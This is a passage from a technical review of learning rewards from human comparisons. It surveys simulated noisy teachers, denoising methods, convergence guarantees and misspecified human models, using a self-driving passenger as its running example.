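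| User must answer | 0.012 | 0.6 |
| User may skip | 0.016 | 0.8 (0.9 in another passage) |
| User may skip, and the learner plans for it | 0.003 | 0.23 |

Skipping helped, but a more accurate model of the user made the learner much worse. Basu and colleagues attribute this to a bad interaction with volume removal, the rule they used to choose questions. A plausible mechanism is that volume removal favors questions with unpredictable answers. A learner that doesn't account for skipping picks questions on which all the features look equally important, and the user harmlessly skips the second part. A learner that does account for skipping ranks those questions lower and may choose ones just short of the threshold, where the user has to answer but is close to guessing.

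Ten students with at least a year's driving experience each answered 20 plain and 20 richer questions, and could skip a question when unsure. In ten new road situations, they chose the trajectory learned from the richer questions 74% of the time. They also rated it higher for matching what they wanted and for combining safety with efficiency (p < 0.001 for both).

So the richer questions did better with oracle users, noisy users and people. This is decent evidence that the ranking carries over, although 20 richer questions can yield up to 40 answers, and the comparison doesn't count the extra effort. The study also can't show how much of the gain came from the feature answers and how much from more accurate comparisons. Participants did think the feature questions made them better at comparing the two trajectories, rating that statement 6.3 out of 7.

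### Five imperfect teachers

Deep reinforcement learning has a standard set of imperfect simulated users. Lee and colleagues built them for their benchmark by changing the oracle in one respect at a time:

| Teacher | Rule | Setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stochastic | Chooses at random according to the choice model | β = 1 |
| Mistaken | Finds the oracle's answer, then reverses it with a fixed probability | 10% |
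| Myopic | Prefers the higher total, but gives earlier moments less weight | Factor of 0.9 per step |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if both clips fall below a minimum total | 10% of the system's current average for a clip of that length |
| Tie-giving | Answers "equal" if the totals differ by less than a threshold | The same 10% |

The myopic teacher simulates someone who mostly remembers the end of a clip. In a clip of 50 steps, the last ten carry about 65% of the weight. This teacher is never random, so it always gives the same answer to the same question.

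The researchers tested two learning methods, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, on two walking tasks and two manipulation tasks, with ten runs each. Neither method had information about which teacher it was learning from. Both did fairly well with the oracle, the skipping teacher and the tie-giving teacher, but often did badly with the stochastic and mistaken ones. PEBBLE beat PrefPPO on most tasks.

On the harder walking task, which used a four-legged robot, the teachers that skipped questions or declared ties were more useful than the oracle, so perfect answers are not always the best training data. An oracle gives the same firm answer whether one clip is much better or only slightly better, and a reward model trained on those answers learns to predict large differences where there are only tiny ones.

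On the same task, picking questions where an ensemble disagreed, or where a single reward model was least certain, worked better than picking them at random, but picking them to cover a wide variety of behaviour did not. The uncertainty-based rules led to better walking even though the tie-giving teacher answered "equal" more often. But that teacher answers "equal" when two clips are about equally good, whereas a person might guess.

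The results are hard to compare across tasks because β stays at 1, while the thresholds for skipping and ties adjust to the scale of each task's rewards. If one task's rewards are ten times larger than another's, the stochastic teacher will make far fewer mistakes on it for that reason alone.

### What a tie or a skipped question means

Declining to choose has three meanings in the designs described so far. In the benchmark, a tie means the clips are about equally good, and a skipped question means both are bad. For Basu and colleagues, "I don't know" means no feature stands out as the reason. A passenger who presses "I don't know" could mean any of these, or could have looked away.

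The learner must either treat the answer as a tie or discard it. Treating it as a tie pulls the predicted gap between the clips towards zero, which helps when the clips really are equal but misleads the learner when the passenger missed what happened. Discarding it avoids that mistake but loses information, though researchers disagree about how much. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, drop ties because they consider them uninformative for training, whereas Bıyık and colleagues found that discarding them usually slowed learning.

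All these designs also assume that people know when they can't tell which clip is better. Li and colleagues argue that someone without expertise may not notice that two clips are equivalent and will confidently pick one. A tie button doesn't help with those answers, because it only helps people who hesitate. The simulated users in these experiments always hesitate exactly when they should.

### Close calls and careless slips

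The stochastic teacher makes most of its mistakes on close calls, while the mistaken teacher is equally likely to get any question wrong. *Residual Reward Models* tested learners with both on a task in which a robot arm presses a button. With the stochastic teacher, one standard method succeeded 71.8% of the time. With the mistaken teacher, a different standard method succeeded 16.0% of the time when 10% of answers were reversed and 2.3% when 15% were. Because the methods differed, these figures aren't strictly comparable. The second method trained for longer, however, so its poor result is unlikely to be due to too little training.

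The training procedure suggests why reversed answers do so much harm. After each answer, a deep learner adjusts its reward model slightly, moving the predicted reward gap towards the clip the person chose. With β = 1, the strength of this pull equals the probability the model had given to the other answer. A wrong answer on a near-tie has a pull of about 0.5, and misjudging a near-tie hardly affects behaviour. On an easy question that the model had right, a wrong answer has a pull of almost 1 and moves the model away from its correct prediction.

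One common remedy is label smoothing, which trains the model to be 95% sure of each answer instead of 100%. Lee and colleagues tried it with the mistaken teacher on a walking task and found only marginal gains. Another option is to build slips into the choice model. If the passenger presses the wrong button 10% of the time regardless of the question, then

P(answer) = 0.1 + 0.8 × P(answer under the ordinary choice model)

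The table shows how strongly a wrong answer pulls in each case, with β = 1.

| Predicted gap | Ordinary training | Label smoothing | Allowing for 10% slips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| 1 (the van) | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.05 |

Smoothing takes 0.05 off every pull, so it barely weakens the most harmful ones. The slip model nearly removes them, because it treats a very surprising answer as a probable slip. With the slip model, a single answer in the Bayesian version can shift the odds between the two passengers by at most 9 to 1, instead of 3,000 to 1. But the learner also gives little weight to a surprising answer when the passenger is right and the reward model is wrong.

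Although a researcher can in principle estimate β from the answers, doing so doesn't achieve the same thing. Once the length of w is fixed, the pattern of answers across questions shows its direction and their consistency shows β, but a single β can't describe careless slips. Suppose a passenger always knows which option is better but slips on one question in ten, and half the questions have a gap of 1 (harder) and half a gap of 5 (easier). The best-fitting β is about 0.59, which predicts 36% wrong answers on the harder questions and 5% on the easier ones, when the true rate is 10% on both. The learner would give too little weight to correct answers on the harder questions and still overreact to slips on the easier ones.

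*Residual Reward Models* instead starts from the designer's existing rough reward, so the answers only have to correct it. With a simple hand-written starting reward, the robot succeeded 98.8% of the time with 10% of answers reversed, but only 46.0% with 15% reversed. The starting reward limits how far a few bad answers can mislead the system. It can be a poor guide when the goal depends on personal taste, because then the answers have to supply most of the information.

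### Filtering out suspect answers

Denoising methods try to identify wrong answers and remove or correct them. In RIME, a 2024 method that Li and colleagues describe as the state of the art, the learner scores each answer by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the current reward model's prediction. For a firm answer, this score is −ln P(answer), so answers that are less probable under the model get higher scores. RIME treats answers with low scores as correct and reverses some of those with high scores.

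With β = 1 and a gap of 5, a correct answer scores 0.007 and a wrong one scores 5.0, so mistakes on easy questions stand out once the reward model is roughly right. With a gap of 0.1, a correct answer scores 0.64 and a wrong one 0.74, and no threshold can reliably separate them.

The filter also depends on the model it's supposed to protect. If early mistakes have made the model classify a hurried passenger as cautious, that passenger's correct answers will look like errors, and the filter may reverse them. The same problem would arise if a passenger's taste changed.

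Li and colleagues report that RIME copes with up to 30% of randomly reversed answers. TREND, a 2025 method, copes with up to 40%. It uses three reward models that pick out trustworthy answers for one another, but it also needs demonstrations.

Pooling answers from several people is another way to reduce noise. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* sorts users into groups with similar preferences and learns one reward per group from their "good" and "bad" labels. It uses no labels to train the part of the model that represents behaviour, so wrong labels can't distort that part. In simulated walking tasks with few and noisy labels, this served the users better overall than one policy for everyone or a separate policy for each user. Pooling cancels out mistakes that people make independently, but it doesn't correct for something that most people in a group overlook.

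### Mistakes that depend on what the clips show

Most tests of denoising reverse answers at random, so a wrong answer is as likely on one pair of clips as on any other. People probably don't make mistakes like this. Li and colleagues give the example of a clip in which a football is barely visible, so that a viewer overlooks it. They call this feature-dependent noise and describe it with a function N, the probability that the teacher reverses the correct answer for a particular pair:

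P(teacher picks A) = P(A is correct) × (1 − N) + P(B is correct) × N

If N is the same for every pair, this is random reversal. N can also depend on the clips. The simulated teachers make more mistakes when the two clips are similar, when the robot uses much more force in its joints in one clip and so looks unstable, or when the learner's reward model predicts a near-tie. Some teachers combine the near-tie rule with one of the other two.

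The researchers used RIME to train simulated robots when 10% to 40% of the answers were wrong. The table gives the average final return over five runs, where higher is better.

| Which answers are wrong | Walker, 10% / 30% | HalfCheetah, 10% / 30% | Quadruped, 10% / 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random ones | 848 / 363 | 652 / 473 | 575 / 313 |
| Pairs that differ in force | 905 / 625 | 642 / 440 | 568 / 216 |
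| Similar clips | 777 / 517 | 585 / 381 | 443 / 214 |
| Predicted near-ties | 918 / 498 | 550 / 182 | 460 / 195 |
| Similar clips and near-ties | 762 / 369 | 562 / 295 | 326 / 156 |
| Force and near-ties | 728 / 338 | 522 / 403 | 478 / 130 |

Patterned mistakes were usually more harmful than the same number of random ones. Across all the patterns and all three tasks, they led to a lower average return than random mistakes in 83% of comparisons when 10% of answers were wrong, 46% when 20% were wrong, 75% when 30% were wrong and 67% when 40% were wrong. On Walker, several patterns did less harm than random mistakes. Mistakes on pairs that differed in force were often fairly easy to handle, and the researchers think this is because RIME can learn to recognise them as a group.

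Five runs is a small sample, and the results vary widely. For example, random mistakes at the 30% level on Walker gave 363 with a standard deviation of 177. For the combination of force and near-ties, the researchers tried several mixing weights and reported one chosen separately for each task and noise level, which may make the combination look more harmful than a weight fixed in advance would.

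The near-tie teacher also behaves unlike a real person. It answers wrongly on all the pairs with the smallest predicted gaps, whereas someone who can't tell two clips apart would guess and be right about half the time. A person would have to guess on 20% of the questions to get 10% wrong, and the errors would partly cancel out. These results may therefore overstate the harm done when people guess because they are unsure.

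Li and colleagues then compared RIME with three methods that don't try to detect wrong answers. RIME failed to come first in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. They present this as evidence that denoising often doesn't help, but a method no better than the other three would fail to come first 75% of the time. By that standard, RIME did well on Walker and Quadruped and very badly on HalfCheetah. SURF was often the worst method. It uses its own reward model to label extra pairs, so it may multiply the teacher's mistakes.

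The proportion of wrong answers can be a poor guide to the harm they do. When a small vision-language model compared images of a pole balancing on a cart, 46% of its answers were wrong, which is close to guessing. The system still learned to balance the pole fairly well, with a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of answers was wrong at random. Most of the model's mistakes were on similar images, so its answers on clearly different images were still useful. Two larger models made far fewer mistakes, but their returns of −158 and −46 were worse than the returns of about −22 and −23 with random errors. The larger models had only one run each, so this difference may be due to chance.

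No people took part in these experiments, and the researchers call for user studies to find out how often non-experts make such mistakes. It is plausible that people's errors follow patterns like these, but the argument rests on examples. The results do show that a method's score with random reversals doesn't reliably predict its score with another kind of error, even at the same error rate.

### From robustness tests to real people

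A method whose performance declines only slowly as simulated answers get noisier may still fail with real people. In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) cautiously infer from such a slow decline that their method will work with people. They study rewards that depend on what happened earlier, such as a treasure that is worth something only if the robot has already picked up a key. Their simulated user scores each trajectory by its total reward, and the learner has to work out which moments earned it.

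To imitate human uncertainty, they swapped scores between trajectories, varying the share swapped from zero to half. Their best model got worse gradually as the share rose. On almost every measure, it took at least 30% swapped scores to make it perform as badly as a model without memory did with perfect scores. They write that this gives them "some confidence" that their methods will transfer to human labels. They also name two other differences that they did not test: people find it hard to give exact scores, and they can only label a small share of the data. They see using labels from people as the next step after that.

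Their caution is justified, because random swapping is an unusually forgiving kind of error. If a fraction s of the scores is swapped at random, the average score for a trajectory with true total G is roughly

(1 − s) × G + s × (average of all scores)

Suppose the average score is 6 and two trajectories are worth 10 and 2. With half the scores swapped, they get 8 and 4 on average. The difference is smaller but the order is the same, so with enough data the learner can still find out which is better. Randomly reversing comparisons has a similar effect. If a passenger would choose overtaking 73% of the time, reversing 10% of the answers lowers this to 68%, which is still a majority for the better option. Errors like these should therefore cause a gradual decline in performance, if there is enough data and the learner doesn't overreact to individual answers. The benchmark results with 10% of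 answers reversed show that this isn't guaranteed.

Elsewhere in the same paper, Early and colleagues describe human errors that are not random and that swapping scores does not imitate. They cite psychological research on the peak-end rule, which says that people judge an experience largely by its most intense moment and its ending, and they also mention moods that affect later judgements.

A passenger who cares a great deal about keeping clear of cyclists might still choose a trajectory that passes one far too closely. If the cyclist is partly hidden in the clip, the passenger might miss them on 60% of viewings and, each time they do, choose that trajectory because it's faster. Asking more questions like this won't correct the mistake, because most of the answers will be wrong in the same direction. More answers will only strengthen the system's false estimate that the passenger doesn't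 mind close passes.

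## What the convergence results guarantee

The passenger who keeps overlooking a half-hidden cyclist leads the learner to settle on a wrong conclusion. Claims that a learner converges rest on two kinds of evidence, and neither rules this case out. Many papers run a simulation and plot the cosine between the learned and the true weights, which climbs towards 1 as answers accumulate. The curve describes only the users, features and questions in that simulation. Other papers prove a theorem, which covers every user who meets its conditions, including any real person who does.

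### Conditions for convergence

Theorems differ in detail, but most need some version of these five conditions:

| Condition | Oracle user | Passenger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The true reward is among the candidates | Holds if the experimenter draws it from the same family | Fails if they like speed only up to a point and the features can't express that |
| The choice model is correct | Holds if the learner assumes β = ∞ | Nobody knows the correct model |
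| Errors are independent | Holds, because there are no errors | Fails if they overlook the same cyclist every time |
| The preference is fixed | Holds | Fails if they become impatient on the way |
| The questions can tell the candidates apart | Depends on the questions, but any difference in reward is enough | Requires differences that they can notice |

In a typical oracle experiment, the first four conditions hold by construction, so only the last can fail. For example, if the car never reverses in any trajectory, even an oracle's answers provide no information about the weight on avoiding reversing. A rising curve with an oracle user is good evidence that the questions and the update work, but it can't show what happens when any of the first four conditions fails.

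### What independent errors cost

Suppose the learner has 1,024 candidate rewards and considers them equally likely. A perfect yes/no answer can halve the list, so 10 answers are enough to find the right one (2¹⁰ = 1,024). If the passenger instead gives the wrong answer 30% of the time, at random, each answer carries at most

1 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.7 log₂ 0.7 ≈ 0.12 bits

The learner still needs 10 bits, so it needs at least about 84 answers. The same calculation for other error rates gives:

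| Wrong answers | Bits per answer | Minimum number of answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1 | 10 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 19 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 36 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 84 |
| 40% | 0.029 | 344 |
| 45% | 0.0072 | about 1,380 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

When the error rate is close to 50%, the information in each answer is roughly proportional to the square of the error rate's distance from 50%. Raising the error rate from 40% to 45% halves that distance, so the learner needs about four times as many answers.

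The simplest way to deal with such errors is to repeat each question and go with the majority. With 30% wrong answers, the majority of 15 repeats is right about 95% of the time. This is inefficient, because ten questions would take 150 answers and the learner would still have only a 60% chance of getting all ten right. In principle, though, more repeats can bring that chance arbitrarily close to 100%.

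Repeating a question improves accuracy only if the errors are independent. Suppose the passenger misreads 30% of the questions, in the same way every time. The majority of 15 answers to the same question is then right 70% of the time, the same as a single answer. But a learner that assumes independent errors at a rate of 30% still becomes more confident with each repeat. Each identical answer multiplies the odds by 7/3, so on a misread question, 15 of them turn even odds into odds of about 330,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer.

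Repeating the question would not expose the problem if the learner estimated the error rate from the repeats. Fifteen identical answers would be unusual for someone who slips at random 30% of the time, so the learner would estimate that this passenger almost never slips and give the wrong answers even more weight. Finding a persistent error would require a question that removes its cause, such as one that shows the cyclist from another angle.

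### A guarantee for "good" and "bad" labels

Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, prove a guarantee that allows for noisy answers. Their teacher doesn't compare trajectories but labels single actions as "good" or "bad". The probability of the label "good" for an action z is f(z), and the learner has a set of candidate functions for f. The theorem assumes that the true f is in this set, that each label is an independent random draw, and that noise is bounded:

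|f(z) − ½| > Δ for every action z

The margin Δ is the teacher's minimum accuracy minus the 50% expected from guessing. A teacher who is right at least 80% of the time has a margin of 0.3, and an oracle, which is always right, has the maximum margin of 0.5.

The learner first explores without reward and stores the actions it has tried. It then builds a list of actions to ask the teacher about. At each step, it considers the candidate functions that roughly agree on the actions already listed, and adds the action on which two of them disagree most. This rule doesn't depend on the teacher's answers, so the learner can send the teacher the whole list at once. Finally, it fits a function to the labels by least squares and classifies an action as good if its predicted chance of being labeled "good" is above 50%.

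With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the learner classifies every stored action correctly after a number of questions of the order of

(dim² + dim × log(1/δ)) × log²(dim) / Δ²

Here dim measures the complexity of the candidate set, and for d features it grows at most in proportion to d. Doubling the number of features therefore roughly quadruples the bound. The margin enters as 1/Δ², in line with the table above. A teacher who is right 55% of the time has a margin of 0.05, and the bound is 100 times as high as for an oracle. (The formula omits a constant factor, so it shows how the number of questions grows but not what the number is.)

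The bound does not depend on how close to optimal the final behaviour has to be, because rewards in this setting are either 0 or 1. Once the learner has every label right, it has nothing more to learn about the reward. Getting closer to optimal behaviour takes more exploration but no more of the teacher's time.

Kong and Yang tested the method only in simulation. It needed about 70 questions to get within 0.02 of the best possible result, compared with about 200 for a learner that didn't choose its questions. With the number of questions fixed, the average error was 0.05 for a margin of 0.02 and 0.005 for a margin of 0.1.

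The theorem's usefulness for real people depends on how it defines the true reward. It counts an action as good if the teacher calls it good more than half the time. A passenger who overlooks the cyclist on 60% of viewings, and calls the close pass good whenever that happens, can meet every condition with a margin just under 0.1. The learner will then very probably classify close passes as good, which is correct by the theorem's definition. The theorem therefore guarantees that the learner will find out what the person usually says. Inferring what the person wants from this requires a further assumption, which no number of answers can check.

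### Bounds for comparison queries

Guarantees for comparison queries usually assume the standard choice model. In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) study a learner that has recorded behaviour but can't try anything new, as might happen in intensive care. They assume that the true reward is among the candidates, that rewards are bounded, and that answers follow the choice model. The shortfall in the final behaviour is then at most the sum of two terms. The first comes from gaps in the recorded data, and more answers don't reduce it. The second comes from error in estimating the reward and shrinks roughly as 1/√N after N answers, so halving it takes four times as many answers.

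The reward term also contains a factor κ, the inverse of the slope of the choice curve at its flattest point. κ is about 5 if total rewards lie between 0 and 1, about 150 if they lie between 0 and 5, and about 22,000 if they lie between 0 and 10. It grows because people almost always give the same answer when one option is much better than the other, so we can tell from their answers that the gap in reward is large, but hardly how large.

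*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, a 2025 paper on training language models from human feedback, contains a bound that is simple enough to work through. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) adds up the squared errors in the learned reward gaps over all the questions asked. If answers follow the choice model and rewards lie between 0 and 1, this total stays below a constant times ln(number of candidates/δ), however many questions there are. The average error per question must therefore fall. (The printed constant is 2e, but the argument appears to need its square, about 30. This changes the size of the bound but not the rate.)

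With 1,024 candidates and a 5% chance of failure, the total is at most about 293. After 1,000 answers, the typical error could still be as high as 0.54 on gaps that can't exceed 1, so the bound is nearly useless. After 10,000 answers, the limit falls to 0.17. A real learner may do far better, since these are upper limits. The bound also covers only the pairs that the learner asked about, so it doesn't limit the error on a new road situation unless the earlier questions resembled it.

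### Where the belief goes when the choice model is wrong

A Bayesian learner still converges when its choice model is wrong. In the earlier example of the overlooked cyclist, suppose the car's model allows for two kinds of passenger. One who cares about cyclists would choose the close pass 27% of the time, and one who doesn't would choose it 73% of the time. The real passenger cares but chooses it 60% of the time because they often don't notice the cyclist.

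Each choice of the close pass multiplies the odds in favour of "doesn't care" by 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, and each choice of the other trajectory divides them by the same amount. After 50 answers, about 30 for the close pass and 20 for the other trajectory, the odds are roughly 2.7¹⁰, or 22,000 to 1, in favour of the wrong candidate. After 100 answers they are close to 500 million to 1. The belief concentrates on whichever candidate predicts the answers best. Neither predicts that 60% of answers will favour the close pass, but 73% is closer to that than 27%.

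Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove the general version for the standard choice model (Bradley–Terry). Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real and predicted answer frequencies, averaged over pairs in proportion to how often each pair appears in the data. If some reward reproduces all the real frequencies, the learner finds those frequencies. Otherwise it finds the closest fit. *Mind the Gap* (2026) extends guarantees for preference learning to the case where no candidate reward fits exactly, by adding terms for the mismatch between the model and the answers. Collecting more answers doesn't remove that mismatch.

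The learner's confidence can be high even when every candidate fits badly, because it measures only how much better one candidate fits than the others. Comparing the predicted frequency with the observed one is a better check. In the example, a predicted 73% against an observed 60% over 100 answers would look suspicious. But if the car's candidates also included a third passenger, who mildly likes the close pass and would choose it exactly 60% of the time, that candidate would fit perfectly and the comparison would not reveal a problem.

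*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that comparison data alone, however it is analysed, can't generally separate a person's reward from their attention and from default tendencies, such as a habit of picking the first option. Answers can split almost evenly between two options because the options are about equally good, or because the difference is large but hard to notice. Under the standard choice model, a nearly even split always implies a small difference. Xing suggests that other signals could help, and finds that response times in a data set on visual judgements provide information about the size of the difference that the answers alone don't.

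### Errors that slow learning and errors that misdirect it

Some mistakes in the choice model, such as assuming the wrong β, do no lasting harm. A wrong β changes the length of the learned weights but not their direction, so a uniformly low β only slows learning. According to Xing, distinguishing a gap of δ from a gap of −δ takes on the order of 1/(β²δ²) answers, so a passenger with a β of 0.1 needs 100 times as many questions as one with a β of 1.

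The error is more serious if β varies between questions, as it seemed to in Basu and colleagues' pilot. Xing gives an example with three options in which uneven attention reverses the learned ranking even though most answers to each question are correct, and the same can happen in the car.

Suppose trajectories A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0 to the passenger. The clip of A is so dark that β is only 0.1 for any comparison with it, but B and C are easy to see and β is 1. After 1,000 comparisons of each pair, the expected results are:

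| Pair | Better option wins | Worse option wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 525 | 475 |
| A and C | 550 | 450 |
| B and C | 731 | 269 |

When every pair appears equally often, the fitted standard choice model ranks options by their total wins. A has 525 + 550 = 1,075 wins and B has 475 + 731 = 1,206, so the learner ranks B first. The fitted scores imply that B would beat A about 54% of the time, although A won most of their direct comparisons. A million answers in the same proportions would give the same result. A is the better trajectory, but it ranks lower because people found its advantages hard to see and B won many easy comparisons with C.

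The choice of questions also affects the result when the choice model is wrong, as the dispute over conjoint analysis suggested it could. If the learner compared A with B four times as often as it compared the other pairs, the fit would put A first again. This happens because pairs that appear more often count for more in the fit, as the weighting in Pukdee and colleagues' theorem shows. Simulations that compare selection rules on users who follow the choice model can't detect this effect.

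There is some evidence of this kind of mismatch in real data. If one reward explained the answers, the log odds of A beating C would equal the log odds of A beating B plus those of B beating C. In the example, the log odds of A beating C should be 1.1 but are 0.2. Xing tested this on people's votes in Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two language models' responses, and found deviations larger than chance would produce. Uneven attention could explain the deviations, but so could visitors with different tastes voting on different prompts. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the standard model doesn't fit than that uneven attention is the reason.

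### How small an error in the model can matter

No model of people is exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct reward. The main theoretical work on this concerns inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from a person's behaviour instead of their answers to questions. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) analyses what a learner would infer from unlimited data if its model of the person were wrong.

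Their most relevant result is that a learner that assumes people always act optimally, which is equivalent to assuming an oracle, has no guarantee under any misspecification. A learner that assumes the usual noisy choice rule still correctly ranks all possible ways of behaving, whatever the error in β. If it only needs to find the best behaviour, it also tolerates quite different kinds of noise. The person must take every action with some positive probability and the best ones most often, but the other probabilities can be anything.

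This is consistent with the example of the dark clip, where the better option also won most of the time in every comparison. Skalse and Abate's learner is given how often the person takes each action in each situation, and can always find a reward that reproduces those frequencies exactly. With three trajectories, the learner has to fit three frequencies using only two differences in score, so it cannot match them all exactly. Skalse and Abate rule out such cases by requiring that the person never behaves in a way that is impossible under the learner's model.

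In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) tried to bound the error in the inferred reward by the error in the learner's model of the person. They first show that for any problem with continuous actions, any observed data and any tolerance, however small, they can construct a person who behaves within that tolerance of the model in every situation, but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half of the largest possible. The construction is contrived, because the person deviates from the model only at the exact actions in the data. In their worked example, a person with a particular taste favours a tiny interval around the observed action by a factor of a billion.

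The good news is a bound that holds under an extra assumption:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence between the model and the person

The assumption of strong log-concavity means that the logarithm of an action's probability curves downwards everywhere as the reward parameters change, with a curvature of at least c. A slight error in the model can move the peak of this curve a long way if the curve is almost flat, but not if the peak is sharp. When there are several features, one comparison query can't provide enough curvature, because some changes in the weights leave the difference in reward between the two trajectories the same. A varied set of queries can provide curvature in those directions too, which is again the condition that the queries must distinguish between the candidates.

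Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence for particular biases, including short-sightedness. People discount later rewards, and the learner may assume the wrong discount factor. The bound rises in proportion to the error, but it can be far too loose to guarantee anything useful about the reward. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.99 for the learner and 0.98 for the person, it is 500.

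Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to measuring the error by the distance between two sets of reward parameters. This measure puts a very weak preference for overtaking close to a very weak preference for staying behind, although the two favour opposite behaviour. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance from 0 to 1 that is zero only when two rewards rank all ways of behaving identically. They also criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that a single reward fits the data best, which is often untrue, and for leaving open whether log-concavity is usually realistic.

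By the new measure, no model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, including the usual noisy choice rule, is robust to small deviations in the observed behaviour. Two people with opposite but extremely weak preferences both act almost at random, so a tiny change in behaviour can make one look like the other.

An error in the discount factor can be just as harmful, however small it is. Skalse and Abate proved that the distance between the two rewards can still reach at least 0.5, which means that they are nearly unrelated. In 2022, before this theorem, they had supposed that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to similar behaviour. It may not, because some rewards contain hidden bonuses, such as a reward for entering a street and an equivalent penalty for leaving it. These cancel out at one discount factor and so don't affect behaviour, but at a slightly different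 one they leave a remainder, which grows with the size of the bonuses and has no upper limit.

The two groups disagree partly because they consider different sets of rewards. Skalse and Abate allow any reward, including ones with huge hidden bonuses, but acknowledge that restricting the set could remove some of their negative results. Limiting a passenger's reward to seven driving features leaves much less room for such bonuses, but this helps only if the restricted set still contains the passenger's true reward. Comparison queries also avoid part of the problem because the learner only has to model how someone judges two trajectories, not how they would plan a drive. The theorems don't show how much safer this is.

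They also disagree about whether confusing two weak preferences matters. If the passenger hardly cares whether the car overtakes, getting it wrong does little harm, and a distance that ignores preference strength exaggerates the problem. Xing's distinction weakens this argument, because people's answers are also close to 50% when a difference is important but hard to see, and the learner can't distinguish that case from a weak preference.

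Some experiments measure the effect of errors more ordinary than the worst cases. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with various biases on random decision problems and a driving task. Learners that assumed the standard noisy choice rule inferred these people's preferences far less accurately than learners that had the right model of the biases. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they can't see the better one further away. A learner that assumes they can see both concludes that the nearer reward must be almost as good.

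Hong and colleagues got more encouraging results in simple grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game. The error in the learned reward shrank, without sudden jumps, as the learner's model got closer to the simulated person. They then collected landing attempts from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. They trained a program to imitate these attempts and used it as the simulated person. The error again fell as they moved the learner's model step by step from near-perfect play towards the imitation.

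This experiment is the closest that the theoretical work on misspecification comes to a test with people, and its conditions were favourable. The reward had a single unknown number, the position of the landing pad, and the researchers could measure the error because they had placed the pad themselves. The learner's model also moved directly towards the correct one. In practice, a researcher who improves a model of people may correct one bias but leave another, and the experiment doesn't show whether the learned reward would still improve steadily in that case.

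## Preferences that change during learning

The convergence results also assume that the passenger's preferences stay the same throughout the questions. Suppose instead that a passenger is hurried half the time and cares only about speed, and is nervous the other half and cares only about distance to other cars. Their weights for speed and clearance are (1, 0) when hurried and (0, 1) when nervous. The reward for overtaking the van is then 5 higher than for staying behind it when they are hurried, and 5 lower when they are nervous. With β = 1, the passenger chooses to overtake 99.3% of the time when hurried and 0.7% when nervous, which averages to 50%.

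A learner that assumes one fixed reward infers from this that the passenger values speed and clearance equally, so it treats the van question as a tie. The table compares the switching passenger with a steady one whose weights are always (0.5, 0.5).

| What A offers compared with B | Switching passenger picks A | Steady passenger picks A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 more speed, 5 less clearance (the van) | 50% | 50% |
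| 5 more speed, 5 more clearance | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 10 more speed, 5 less clearance | 50.3% | 92% |

These passengers give the same answers to the top two questions but different answers to the bottom one. Doubling the gain in speed sways someone who weighs speed against clearance, but not someone who is thinking only about clearance at the time. No single reward fits all three rows, so a learner that allows only one fits a compromise and treats whatever it doesn't explain as noise.

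The car then drives by that compromise. If a trajectory C scores 4 for both speed and clearance, the steady passenger's weights rank it above A and B. The switching passenger gets a reward of 4 from C in either mood, when a car that knew the mood could have given them 6. (C is still a sensible choice for a car that doesn't know the mood, because always choosing A or always choosing B would average 3.5.)

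Compromises can also be dangerous. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) describes a car turning left across a lane where a truck hides an oncoming car. An aggressive driver avoids the crash by finishing the turn quickly and a timid one by braking hard, but a car that learns from a mixture of the two may not turn quickly enough or brake hard enough to avoid it.

### What comparisons can reveal about a mixture

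Pairwise comparisons can fail to identify a mixture, which is a set of rewards with a probability for each. But Basu and colleagues overstate this limit in their 2019 study of reward dynamics, where they cite earlier theory as showing that comparisons can only be used to learn a single reward.

Two hypothetical passengers each spend half their time in one mood and half in another. Each says whether to overtake the van and whether to close the gap when another car wants to merge.

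| Passenger | One mood | The other mood |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | Overtake, close the gap | Stay behind, let the car in |
| Second | Overtake, let the car in | Stay behind, close the gap |

Both passengers give each of the two answers to every question half the time. If the questions come on separate occasions, no number of answers shows which preferences belong together. *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data* (2014) gives an example with four options in which even choices among three at a time don't reveal this.

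But this example depends on an exact half-and-half split. If each passenger spent 60% of the time in the mood in the left-hand column, the first passenger would close the gap 60% of the time and the second 40%. More generally, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that pairwise comparisons identify a mixture of two rewards over at least five options, except for special combinations that a random draw has zero probability of producing.

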